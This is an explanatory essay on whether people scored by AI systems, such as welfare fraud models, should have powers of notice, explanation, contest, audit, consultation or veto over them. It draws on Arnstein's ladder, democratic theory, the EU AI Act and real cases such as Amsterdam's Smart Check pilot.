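# Should people subject to an AI system have standing to audit or veto it?

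## What would it mean for people subject to an AI system to have standing over it?

Public agencies, banks, employers and platforms use AI systems to score, rank, monitor and sort people. Those people seldom help choose the system, and the organisation that runs it does most of the checking. Whether they should also be able to examine, challenge or stop the system is a question of standing. Standing here means a recognised right to start a review, complaint or lawsuit and to get an answer. Courts use the word more narrowly, for the rule on who may sue.

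### A claimant and her score

An invented case makes the terms easier to follow. The city of Calder pays social assistance to residents on low incomes and handles 10,000 applications a year. It bought a model from a software company, which trained it on the results of past fraud investigations. The model gives every application a risk score from 0 to 100, and those above 70 go to the fraud team. Teresa, a single mother who cleans offices, applies after her employer cuts her shifts. Her income is irregular and she has had three addresses in two years. Her application scores 81. An investigator asks for six months of bank statements and withholds her first payment until he has read them. He decides whether she gets the money, and the score is used only to select her application for investigation.

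Real systems divide the work similarly. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, a municipal entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a risk model that picks who must attend an investigation interview, while staff decide entitlement. In Britain, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits, was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, the department said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

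Being selected for investigation can itself harm people. Amsterdam's investigators may demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes turn up at their homes unannounced, and payments can stall in the meantime. More than half of the investigations into applications there find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. The share cleared is even larger in Britain, where the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of reviewed claims were incorrect in 2024–25.

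The parties with a stake in Calder's model differ in what they can see and change. The software company is the developer. It knows the code, the training data and its own test results, and it can rebuild the model, but it learns what happened to Teresa only if Calder passes that on. Calder is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. It holds every score and every outcome, and can move the threshold or switch the model off. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, sees mostly what it asks for and can order only what its statute allows. Teresa is a subject, meaning a person about whom the system produces a score, decision or recommendation, whether or not she uses it. She sees only a letter about bank statements and can change only the paperwork she sends back.

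Affected persons are a wider class that includes anyone who gains or loses from the system, such as Teresa's children, the landlord waiting for her rent, and the caseworkers who used to spot odd applications themselves. It also includes taxpayers, who bear the cost of wrongful payments and whose interest in the model may conflict with hers.

In practice, a deployer can see much more about an AI system than the people subject to it can. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* assesses the fairness of a model that screens requests for advance payments, of which the department made 1.4 million in 2024–25. According to passages in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department found that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, even though their referrals were less likely to prove correct. A claimant could not have worked this out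 from her own letter.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The least Teresa could have is notice, meaning a line in the letter telling her that a model scored her application. Governments also notify the general public, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, a welfare model it piloted in 2023. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register disclosed that it used 15 data points to label applications as worth investigating or not. Residents can learn from such an entry that the model exists, but an applicant can't learn from it how the model assessed her.

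Teresa would learn from an explanation that the addresses and the irregular income raised her score. Some people want much more than that. Ceylan, whose account of the Dutch welfare system appears in a dissertation by Kersing (2026), asks to see everything the municipality holds on citizens, including the notes.

Contesting means challenging a particular decision and having it reconsidered by someone who can change it. Teresa might show that two of her three addresses were stays on her sister's sofa, and get her payment released. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test of whether people can really contest a decision. They must be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Calder could pass that test in every case and still run a bad model, because a successful challenge doesn't change the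 threshold or the training data.

An audit is a structured examination of what a system does and to whom, measured against a stated criterion. Suppose, for example, that 300 of Calder's 10,000 applications contain a serious error, and the model flags 1,000 applications, including 200 of those 300. Then 800 people face an investigation over a correct application. Suppose also that single parents file 2,000 of the applications, make serious errors no more often than others, and account for 400 of those 800 people. The model then wrongly flags about one in five single parents whose applications are correct (400 of 1,940), against about one in twenty of everyone else (400 of 7,760). Teresa's file shows no sign of this disparity, which can be found only if someone thinks to compare single parents with everyone else across all the files.

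That last step depends on who sets the criterion. Amsterdam defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across demographic groups, and tested for it. The journalists ran their own analysis and found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center version. The city replied that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

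Consultation would bring Teresa, or people who speak for claimants, into the discussion before Calder signs the contract. They could object to using the model at all, which an appeal against one decision does not allow. But Calder could still buy it over their objections. For that reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes judging participation by whether the risks people raise lead to a redesign, a suspension or an end to the system.

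A veto lets its holder block the introduction or continued use of a system unless a neutral body overrules the refusal. Nobody seriously proposes that Teresa alone should be able to switch off a city's model. A body elected by claimants might hold the power, and Calder would then have to win its consent or persuade an arbitrator to overrule it.

In Amsterdam, being consulted fell far short of having a veto. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, heard a detailed presentation on Smart Check in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables, then went ahead with a live pilot that scored nearly 1,600 applications. The alderman in charge ended the project in November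 2023, twenty months after the Participation Council's advice, because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city wrote on openresearch.amsterdam that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. By the standard of *Just AI Governance*, the Participation Council did get a redesign. It did not get the suspension it asked for, and officials made the later decision to end the project themselves.

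The order of the six powers roughly follows how much of the system each one reaches, from a single letter to the system's existence, though an audit whose findings bind the city would do more for Teresa than a consultation the city may ignore. Holding one power doesn't mean holding the ones below it. A body could veto Calder's model without having examined it, and an auditor could expose every fault in it without having any say over whether it runs. So an argument that people need to know how a system treats them supports an audit but doesn't by itself support a veto. Unlike an audit, a veto also keeps the older method in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose own flagging was biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

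### Arnstein's ladder

Planners argued about the same gradations long before cities bought software. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes to rank eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on the subject and was scathing about what officials counted as participation.

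The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation, in which officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support, and therapy, in which officials try to cure participants of their supposed failings. Arnstein classes both as non-participation. She classes the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people hear and speak, and under placation some sit on boards, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, count as citizen power.

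Vetoes appear in the upper part of the ladder. At the partnership rung, a residents' organisation in Philadelphia held five of eleven seats on the committee for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. The committee's agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had resolved their differences through negotiation. The residents also had more than $20,000 a month for their own staff and technicians, but the city council kept a final veto under federal law. Delegated power, a higher rung, can give a separate citizens' group a veto if negotiation fails.

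| Power | What it gives Teresa | Usual holder | Usual timing | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns that a model scored her | One person | After deployment | Informing |
| Explanation | She learns what raised her score | One person | After deployment | Informing |
| Contest | Someone reconsiders her case | One person | After deployment | None |
| Audit | She and others learn whom the model wrongly flags | A group or its experts | Before or after | None |
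| Consultation | Claimants state objections before the purchase | A group | Before deployment | Consultation or placation |
| Veto | Claimants' representatives can block the model | A group | Before or after | Partnership or delegated power |

Two of the six powers, appeal and auditing, have no rung on Arnstein's ladder because she ranked control over plans. Even an effective appeal against one decision gives no control over a plan. Arnstein doesn't include auditing as a separate power, but she comes close when she says that partnership works best if a citizens' group can hire and fire its own technicians and lawyers.

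Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, because neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also listed objections to community control, including higher cost, fragmented public services and openings for opportunists, so a higher rung means more power but not necessarily a better outcome. Writers on AI have still found the ladder useful for challenging inflated claims of participation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" AI projects in the tokenistic middle of the ladder, since surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports give people no enforceable influence. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compress the ladder into four tiers for AI. The lowest tier treats people as consumers who may fill in a feedback form.

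### Who holds a power, and when

Suppose Calder's council passes a rule that the benefits office must tell applicants when a model has scored them, and the office forgets to tell Teresa. If the rule creates only an agency duty, an obligation that the people affected cannot enforce, the council may reprimand the office, but Teresa can only complain. If it creates an invocable right, an entitlement she can use directly against the deployer, she can go to a tribunal and ask for a remedy. The two versions of the rule may differ only in the enforcement clause. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that North Carolina's policy for its own agencies requires notice but disclaims any enforceable right.

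Still, one advantage of duties is that they can protect people who never complain, perhaps because they lack the time or fear the office that pays them. But duties fail when the officials who should enforce them lose interest, and then only a right lets Teresa act for herself.

A person can use an individual power without calling a meeting or winning a majority, but it mostly affects only their own case. Mushkani and colleagues distinguish rights to an explanation or to contest a decision from a "power right", which lets communities shape a system's aims, its data and the risks it may run. Giving power to a group raises the problem of who speaks for it. Arnstein reported that in most Model Cities programmes, the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest.

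Timing matters as much. Before deployment, Calder can still choose another model, or none, at little cost, but nobody yet knows how this one will behave on live applications. Smart Check behaved differently in its live pilot than in testing. In early tests it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The team reweighted the training data, and the bias between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. But in the live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Auditors who stopped at launch would have approved it. After deployment the evidence is better, but Calder has spent the money and some people have already waited for their rent.

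An overseer with any of these powers can also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. A claimants' panel is as vulnerable to capture as a regulator, for instance if Calder picks the panel's members and writes their briefings.

### Existing arrangements

Seven arrangements already put some of these powers in somebody's hands:

- Deployers check their own systems, as DWP did with its advances model.
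- Data protection law gives individuals rights over data about them and over some automated decisions.
- Lawsuits let people ask a judge to intervene, the route by which Dutch activists ended the welfare-fraud system SyRI, as Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, recounts.
- Codetermination makes some employer decisions depend on the agreement of elected employee representatives, often a works council, which the employees of an establishment elect separately from any trade union.
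- Workers' information rights let employees or their representatives find out what a system does, without a power to refuse it.
- In a participatory audit, people affected by a system help choose the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results.
- Community boards are standing bodies of residents or service users that review an organisation's technology, usually with advisory power.

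## Why should being subject to a system give anyone a say over it?

Some cities and employers already share power over their AI systems, but that doesn't show they ought to. Calder could tell Teresa that the model is the city's business and that she will get her money if she qualifies. People who think she deserves more than that give different reasons. Some hold that anyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Others object to whoever runs the system having unchecked power over the people subject to it. Some think an authority owes a hearing to anyone it judges, and some expect Teresa to notice mistakes that Calder would miss. A good reason can still justify only a weak power, so we have to ask how much power each one justifies.

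### Affected or subjected

The best-known argument starts from the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Calder's decision to use its model affected Teresa by delaying her first payment, so on this principle she should be able to influence that decision. Fung and Gray credit the modern wording to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Dahl also saw how far the principle might reach, and recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

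It is hard to decide who counts as affected. Suppose Calder can afford one model and must choose between screening benefit applications and screening applications for disabled parking permits. The first choice affects Teresa and the second affects drivers. If only the people affected by the actual decision may take part in it, nobody knows who they are until the city has decided. The political philosopher Robert Goodin raised this problem in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz (2015) sets out and criticises in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible option might affect. But Calder could also spend the money on roads or give it to a hospital abroad. Goodin accepted the implication that, ideally, almost every person on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

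Goodin conceded that nobody could run such a system and asked for the nearest workable approximation. Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle because they expected it to settle where to draw the line, and on Goodin's reading it no longer can. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version that counts only the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. That would remove most of the world from Calder's list but keep the city's taxpayers.

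Including the taxpayers could leave Teresa worse off. If Calder has 400,000 adults and each of its 10,000 yearly applications comes from a different adult, applicants make up 2.5% of the voters. Goodin thought it harmless to include too many people, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people also vote on prejudice and on mistaken ideas of their interests. Calder's taxpayers also have a real interest in stopping fraud, which may conflict with Teresa's interests. The city could weight each person's influence by their stake, as Fung and Gray discuss, but someone would have to measure the stakes. Dahl worried that the same logic would give more influence to people who pay more tax.

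Other theorists would include everyone who is bound by a decision-maker's rules, whether or not they feel the effects. Lagerspetz illustrates this all-subjected principle with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature too. The principle is easier to apply, since anyone can list a government's subjects before it decides. But Goodin points out, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that states claim a right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so those foreigners would have a claim to vote as well.

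The all-subjected principle is also hard to apply to AI systems. The model scores Teresa, but in the political sense she is subject to Calder, because she has to obey its rules like every other resident. The principle therefore gives her the vote in city elections that she already has. It might also give her a say at work, where an employer makes rules for staff who have no vote on them, though many theorists reserve the principle for states. It gives no say to someone who is refused a loan, because the bank has not told that person to do anything. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties and might work better as part of the all-affected principle. Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), doubts that either principle can settle every case.

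Even if theorists agreed on who belongs in the group, they would still have to say what the group may decide. Goodin notes that both principles identify who should vote on the matters that ought to go to a vote, and that some other principle has to identify those matters. Influence can also take weaker forms than a vote. Fung and Gray's examples include speaking at a council meeting, having a union, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. Carol Gould, whom they quote, would give outsiders democratic input into the decisions that affect them, "if not fully equal participation rights". Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision hurts people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may reveal a different wrong, such as a breach of basic rights.

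### Nozick's suitors and the owner's right to decide

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that being affected by a decision gives a person no claim to a say in it. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* quotes his example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will shape all their lives, but nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on it. In another of his examples, you lend a group of people your bus for a year. They come to depend on it, but when you return they get no vote on whether you may have it back. For Nozick, a say always depends on having the right to make the decision, and the owner of the bus has that right. A bank could make the same argument about its loans and the model that screens them.

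Stilz extends the objection from individuals to organisations. Harvard's decision to reject 35,315 applicants in 2016 mattered a great deal to them. They outnumbered the university's students and faculty, so if each applicant had had a vote, they could have voted to admit themselves.

Defenders of the all-affected principle have a partial answer. Joseph Carens, in a chapter of *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), agrees that only the woman may choose her husband. But he points out that when Nozick was writing, in the early 1970s, other people had already limited her choice through law and custom, since she could not have married a woman. A bank is likewise free to choose its borrowers only within rules that a legislature wrote and can change.

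A better answer is that Teresa isn't much like a suitor. The law entitles her to assistance if her income is low enough, whereas no suitor has a right to be married. If Calder wrongly withholds her money, it fails to give her something it owes, as well as affecting her. Calder also runs its benefits office on behalf of its residents, including Teresa, so it doesn't own the office the way a person owns a bus.

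This answer doesn't help the loan applicant, to whom the bank owes no loan. But Stilz accepts that justice limits an organisation's right to decide. Harvard, for example, may not reject applicants for their race, religion or sex. An applicant rejected by a university or a bank can't tell from one letter whether the organisation respected that limit. So even someone who thinks the owner should decide has a reason to want those decisions checked. Nozick's cases are a strong objection to giving outsiders a vote or a veto, but hardly an objection to an audit.

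As the deployer, Calder can add that if a claimants' panel blocks the fraud model and losses rise, it has to find the money and the panel's members don't. People who don't bear the consequences of a decision may make it carelessly. That is true of the panel, but also of Calder's officials, who don't go without rent while an investigator reads Teresa's bank statements. Since either side may be careless, the sensible remedy is a neutral body that can overrule a refusal. An audit doesn't raise this problem, because Calder keeps both the decision and the liability for it.

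### Living at someone's mercy

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) builds on the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. In his account, one person dominates another when they have the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if they don't use it. He gives the example of a worker who can speak freely about the government at election time, but only because their employer, who could fire them for speaking out, allows it.

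Interference in Pettit's sense includes removing an option, lying about it, attaching a penalty to it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If each new address raises Teresa's score, Calder has attached a penalty to moving house, in the form of a risk of investigation. Pettit counts moving house and getting access to material resources among the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a society. The argument is that nobody should hold unchecked power over another person's basic liberties, and a deployer that can choose a model's variables and threshold as it pleases holds such power over the people it scores, so something must check the deployer. This holds even if Teresa never hears of the model, because on Pettit's account people can live under domination without noticing.

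This argument about power misses some of the harm that comes from error. Pettit holds that an agent can dominate others only if it is aware of its power, so the model itself dominates nobody. If Calder doesn't know that its model wrongly flags single parents more often than other people, the disparity is unfair, but Calder isn't imposing it on them at will.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, thinks the real evil is standing as an inferior to another human being. He calls it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. On that view, Teresa might have a complaint against an investigator who treats her as an inferior, but not against the city. Pettit's account seems to fit her situation better because it holds that a collective agent can dominate too, and she is worried about the city's power over her income.

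But the check on Calder need not come from Teresa. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law can provide that security, and sometimes social norms are enough. A tribunal that could order Calder to release Teresa's payment and stop counting addresses might pass the test, and so might a veto. However, a claimants' body that could block any model for any reason would itself hold unchecked power, for example over taxpayers.

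The case for a veto is stronger at work. Suppose Teresa's cleaning company starts using software that ranks its cleaners and gives the best shifts to those at the top. Her manager can change the formula overnight, and there is no election at which Teresa could object. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson describes many firms as governments that do not answer to the people they govern. The usual reply is that workers can quit. That protects a cleaner who has another job to go to, but the manager keeps the same power over everyone who stays. If leaving is hard and no law or regulator limits how the manager uses the ranking, a veto by the cleaners may be the only check.

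### Reasons and a hearing

Many legal systems require a public authority to give people reasons and a chance to reply before it takes something important from them, which lawyers call due process. One reason for it is accuracy, since hearings catch mistakes. Another is dignity, since a hearing treats the person as someone who can answer for herself, and that matters even when her answer changes nothing. Calder's score can delay the money for Teresa's rent, so Calder should tell her why the score was high and let her reply to someone who can release the payment.

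Calder might object that an investigator makes the decision, not the score. But Teresa has already gone without a payment she needed that month because of the score. A private company might object that constitutional due process, at least in the United States, binds only governments. This is a good legal point, but someone a bank has misjudged has the same interest in answering back as someone a government has misjudged.

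A more serious weakness is that a hearing deals with one person. Teresa can show that two of her addresses were stays on her sister's sofa, but not that the model wrongly flags one in five single parents whose applications are correct. The legal scholar Danielle Citron took up this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated decisions in American public agencies. She argued that programmers can change a rule when they turn it into code, without the public consultation that a rule change normally requires, and that hearing officers then tend to presume the computer is right. She also thought that the courts' usual method, weighing the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, suits software badly, because working out how a system reaches its results is expensive while the benefit builds up over many cases.

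When many cases share the same fault, the reasons for giving each person a hearing become reasons for an audit. Suppose an expert would need 500 hours to work out why Calder's model goes wrong, and the model sends 800 people with correct applications to the fraud team each year. No tribunal would order that much work for Teresa's sake alone, but spread over 800 people it comes to less than 40 minutes each.

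These reasons don't support a veto. As Stilz observes, a benevolent monarch could let every subject plead their case and still give them no power over his decisions. Calder could likewise give all 10,000 applicants a fair hearing and still choose the model alone.

### What the people scored know

According to the argument from knowledge, the people a system scores should be involved in checking it. Any check requires facts about where the system goes wrong, and these people have some that the deployer lacks. For example, Calder's file lists three addresses, but only Teresa knows about the sofa.

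Mushkani and colleagues connect this to Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that city planners damaged neighbourhoods by ignoring what residents knew. They also describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on historical data, it gave more priority than the earlier human-led method to organisations serving communities with higher poverty and limited access to food. The result is encouraging, but the participants designed the system with the organisation that wanted it. Whether outsiders can find the faults in a finished system is a separate empirical question.

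People subject to a system also tend to know about individual cases rather than overall rates. Teresa may suspect that the model disadvantages single parents, but only Calder has the files that could confirm it, and Calder may never think to look. A group of parents would have had good reason to ask Amsterdam about the gap in its bias analysis. Subjects can suggest what to check in the operator's records, which is an argument for the two examining the system together.

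Critics of local control reply that citizen bodies may lack expertise, produce a patchwork of rules and act on local prejudice. Mushkani and colleagues answer that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, communities could set the overall aims while specialists guide the technical parameters. In practice, aims and parameters are hard to separate. Calder's threshold of 70 is a technical parameter, but it also determines how many innocent people the city investigates. An expert can work out how many more errors the city would catch by lowering it to 60, and how many more people would be sent to the fraud team. Whether the extra errors caught justify the extra investigations isn't a technical question, and the expert's opinion on it should count for no more than anyone else's.

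Teresa's view shouldn't count for more either just because she has seen the errors firsthand. She would probably like a threshold of 100. Knowing where a system fails makes someone a valuable witness, but not a fair judge of how to weigh those failures against other people's money. The argument from knowledge therefore supports giving her a place in an audit, but not a veto over the result.

### The vote people already have

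Calder residents who dislike the model can vote out their councillors. This is a serious objection to a veto, because the council answers to taxpayers as well as applicants, and letting a claimants' body overrule it would give one group of residents more than an equal share of power.

Still, voting gives Teresa little influence over the model. Her one vote also has to cover schools, roads and everything else the council does, and the applicants are only 2.5% of the electorate. Stilz imagines factories in Peru that pollute Bolivia, with both countries voting together on what to do about it. Peru's 30 million people can outvote Bolivia's 10 million, and if the Peruvians care mostly about their own jobs, the Bolivians get nothing. A commission that had to hear the Bolivians, and whose decisions they could appeal, might protect them better than the vote. By the same reasoning, a strong right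 of appeal could be worth more to Teresa than a referendum on the model.

Elections also don't guarantee a just result. Carens points out that a community can include everyone it should in a decision and still decide wrongly. If the council approves a model that discriminates, the discrimination is still unacceptable, and someone has to be able to discover it. So elected government is a reason to be cautious about a veto, but it can't replace contesting or auditing the system.

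For private deployers, the equivalent reply is that legislators should regulate and customers should shop around. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, answer that AI companies are closer to the relevant facts than governments are, move faster and operate across borders. These are reasons to build some public involvement into companies as well, though not to let it override the law. Mushkani and colleagues note that markets can overlook people with little purchasing power. Many subjects also aren't customers at all, such as people whose loan applications are screened by a model the bank bought.

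### From having input to having control

Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", which would go much further than an audit by giving communities a right to help govern the systems that affect them. They give four arguments for it. The first, democratic legitimacy, is close to the all-affected principle. The second is that models trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities. The third is that if a few companies control the systems that filter information, they could narrow what people come to believe. The fourth is that society produces the data and so should share in governing it.

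Only the fourth gives someone in Teresa's position a new kind of claim. The company that built Calder's model trained it on past fraud investigations, so earlier claimants supplied the data, presumably without being asked. But the people whose data trained a model are often not the people it is used on. Teresa is a new applicant who contributed nothing, and she has more at stake than a former claimant who has since found a job. A claim based on contribution supports shared control of the dataset, such as the data trusts that Mushkani and colleagues recommend, better than it supports a veto over a model's use.

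Their argument from legitimacy also has a gap. Its premise is that public decisions should include input from the people they affect, and its conclusion is that those people should help govern the system. Consultation would satisfy the premise. Justifying control requires a further reason why input isn't enough, and the argument about domination is the most promising source of one.

Ovadya and colleagues are more careful about this step. Their framework has six levels, based on how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. If Calder adopted it, the city would decide alone at level 0 and take advice from a residents' panel at level 1. At level 2 the panel would write rules that took effect unless the city amended or vetoed them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the city would lose that veto. At level 4 a binding process would start automatically, for example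 whenever the city wanted to buy a new model. At level 5 the democratic system would also control when and how these processes happen. One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, makes binding decisions about individual posts (level 4) but only advises on policy (level 1).

Ovadya and colleagues deliberately keep their framework neutral about which decisions should be democratic, but they offer three conditions that strengthen the moral case for handing over power: the decision harms or benefits third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. Calder's model meets the first two, since wrongful investigations harm applicants, who have no other benefits office to go to. A film recommender would fail the second because people can stop using it.

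Even a binding process of this kind wouldn't necessarily give power to the people being scored. The processes Ovadya and colleagues have in mind generally choose participants by lot to represent a whole population. A random panel of 40 Calder residents would include, on average, one person who had applied for assistance that year. Under the framework, the most affected people are an important source of information for such a panel, but they don't make the decision. Whether they should depends on the arguments above.

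### How much power each argument supports

Most of these arguments are good enough to justify an explanation or an audit, but most can't justify a veto unless an additional claim is established. The last column of the table gives that claim.

| Argument | Strongest power it supports alone | What a veto would also require |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | Audit, to find out whom the system harms | A workable rule for who counts, and a reason why the deployer may not decide |
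| All-subjected principle | Explanation, since people can't vote sensibly on rules they can't see | Proof that the deployer governs people much as a state does, and that they have no vote |
| Non-domination | Contest and audit, both with enforceable remedies | Proof that courts, regulators and the freedom to leave don't restrain the deployer |
| Due process | Contest, and an audit where many cases share a fault | A different argument, since a fair hearing gives no control |
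| Knowledge | Audit, with subjects helping to choose the questions | Proof that subjects also weigh everyone's interests more fairly than the deployer does |

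## What can deployers' own oversight do, and where does it fall short?

Calder could accept every argument for auditing its model and still say that it should do the audit itself. Most oversight of AI systems already works this way. The deployer tests the system, its staff review the results, and outsiders learn only what the deployer must or chooses to disclose.

### The case for leaving it to the deployer

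A deployer has better evidence than anyone outside it. An analyst at Calder has every file and could compare single parents with everyone else in an afternoon. The city can require access to the code in its contract with the software company and hire technical staff who also know the benefits rules. An outside auditor would have to negotiate for the same files, which include the bank records of people who never agreed to share them with outsiders.

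Deployers can also act fast. Calder's model normally flags about 20 applications a week. If a faulty update raised that to 60, Teresa would know only that her payment was late, but an employee watching the logs would notice the increase within days and could switch the model off the same afternoon.

AI companies also tend to give the power to stop a model to the people who run it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown. A month later, according to The Next Web, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model partway through a task. That person would presumably work for the organisation running the model, so a loan applicant whom the model was scoring could not stop it.

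Liability gives the deployer a reason to use these advantages. If the model discriminates, the people it harms may sue Calder, and officials will have to explain themselves to the council. This oversight sometimes works, as when Amsterdam ended Smart Check without a court order. But Amsterdam also chose what to test for, and left out whether applicants had children.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of deployers

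The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. It splits human oversight between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build in the means for people to oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply those people, as VDE, a German engineering association, summarises the split. Article 14 also requires that these people be able to disregard the system's output and stop the system.

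Suppose Calder were in the EU and its model counted as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the city would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell Teresa that it was using a high-risk system on her. If it had reason to think the model endangered people's rights, it would have to suspend the model and inform the provider and the national authority that supervises such systems.

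The Act can oblige Calder to stop, but Teresa can't invoke that obligation herself. Most of these duties fall on the agency, although Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Calder would also have to keep the model's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law set a different period. If Teresa's appeal took eight months to reach a hearing, the log of how the model scored her might already be gone.

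Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment themselves before they first use a system. As passed in 2024, the article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's credit or insurance risk. It doesn't cover most private employers, so Teresa's cleaning company could rank its staff without an assessment.

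The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. Calder would describe how its benefits office planned to use the model, for how long and how often. It would name the groups the model was likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It would explain how staff would oversee the model and what the city would do if the harms occurred, including how people could complain. In similar cases, it could reuse an earlier assessment or the provider's.

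Calder would then send a completed questionnaire to the supervising authority. The article doesn't require it to wait for approval or consult any claimants. An official who had never thought about single parents could leave them off the list of affected groups, and no claimant would have had a chance to point this out. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report coordinated by a Spanish consumer federation, calls the assessment a self-assessment and warns that it could become a box-ticking exercise. It recommends that affected groups take part and that refusing deployment remain a real possibility. The deployer could still make the final decision, though, so these changes wouldn't by themselves give affected groups a veto.

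A deployer also has to work out whether its system is high-risk. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's rights agency (FRA), draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use such systems, and warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. Few companies have a written decision on this, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Teams often point to an organisational chart when asked to prove that they have human oversight.

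None of these duties applies yet. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but nine days before then it published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission wanted technical standards and support tools to be ready first, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until the duties apply, evidence on whether such duties work has to come from elsewhere.

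### Can a human reviewer catch a model's mistakes?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green compared all three approaches with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence was against them.

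A restriction on solely automated decisions would change nothing in Calder, where an investigator already decides. Human discretion helps less than it seems to, because people tend to defer to automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. Green cites London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule good advice. American judges often detained defendants despite a risk model's recommendation to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, explanations of a model's output, which are supposed to make oversight meaningful, led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

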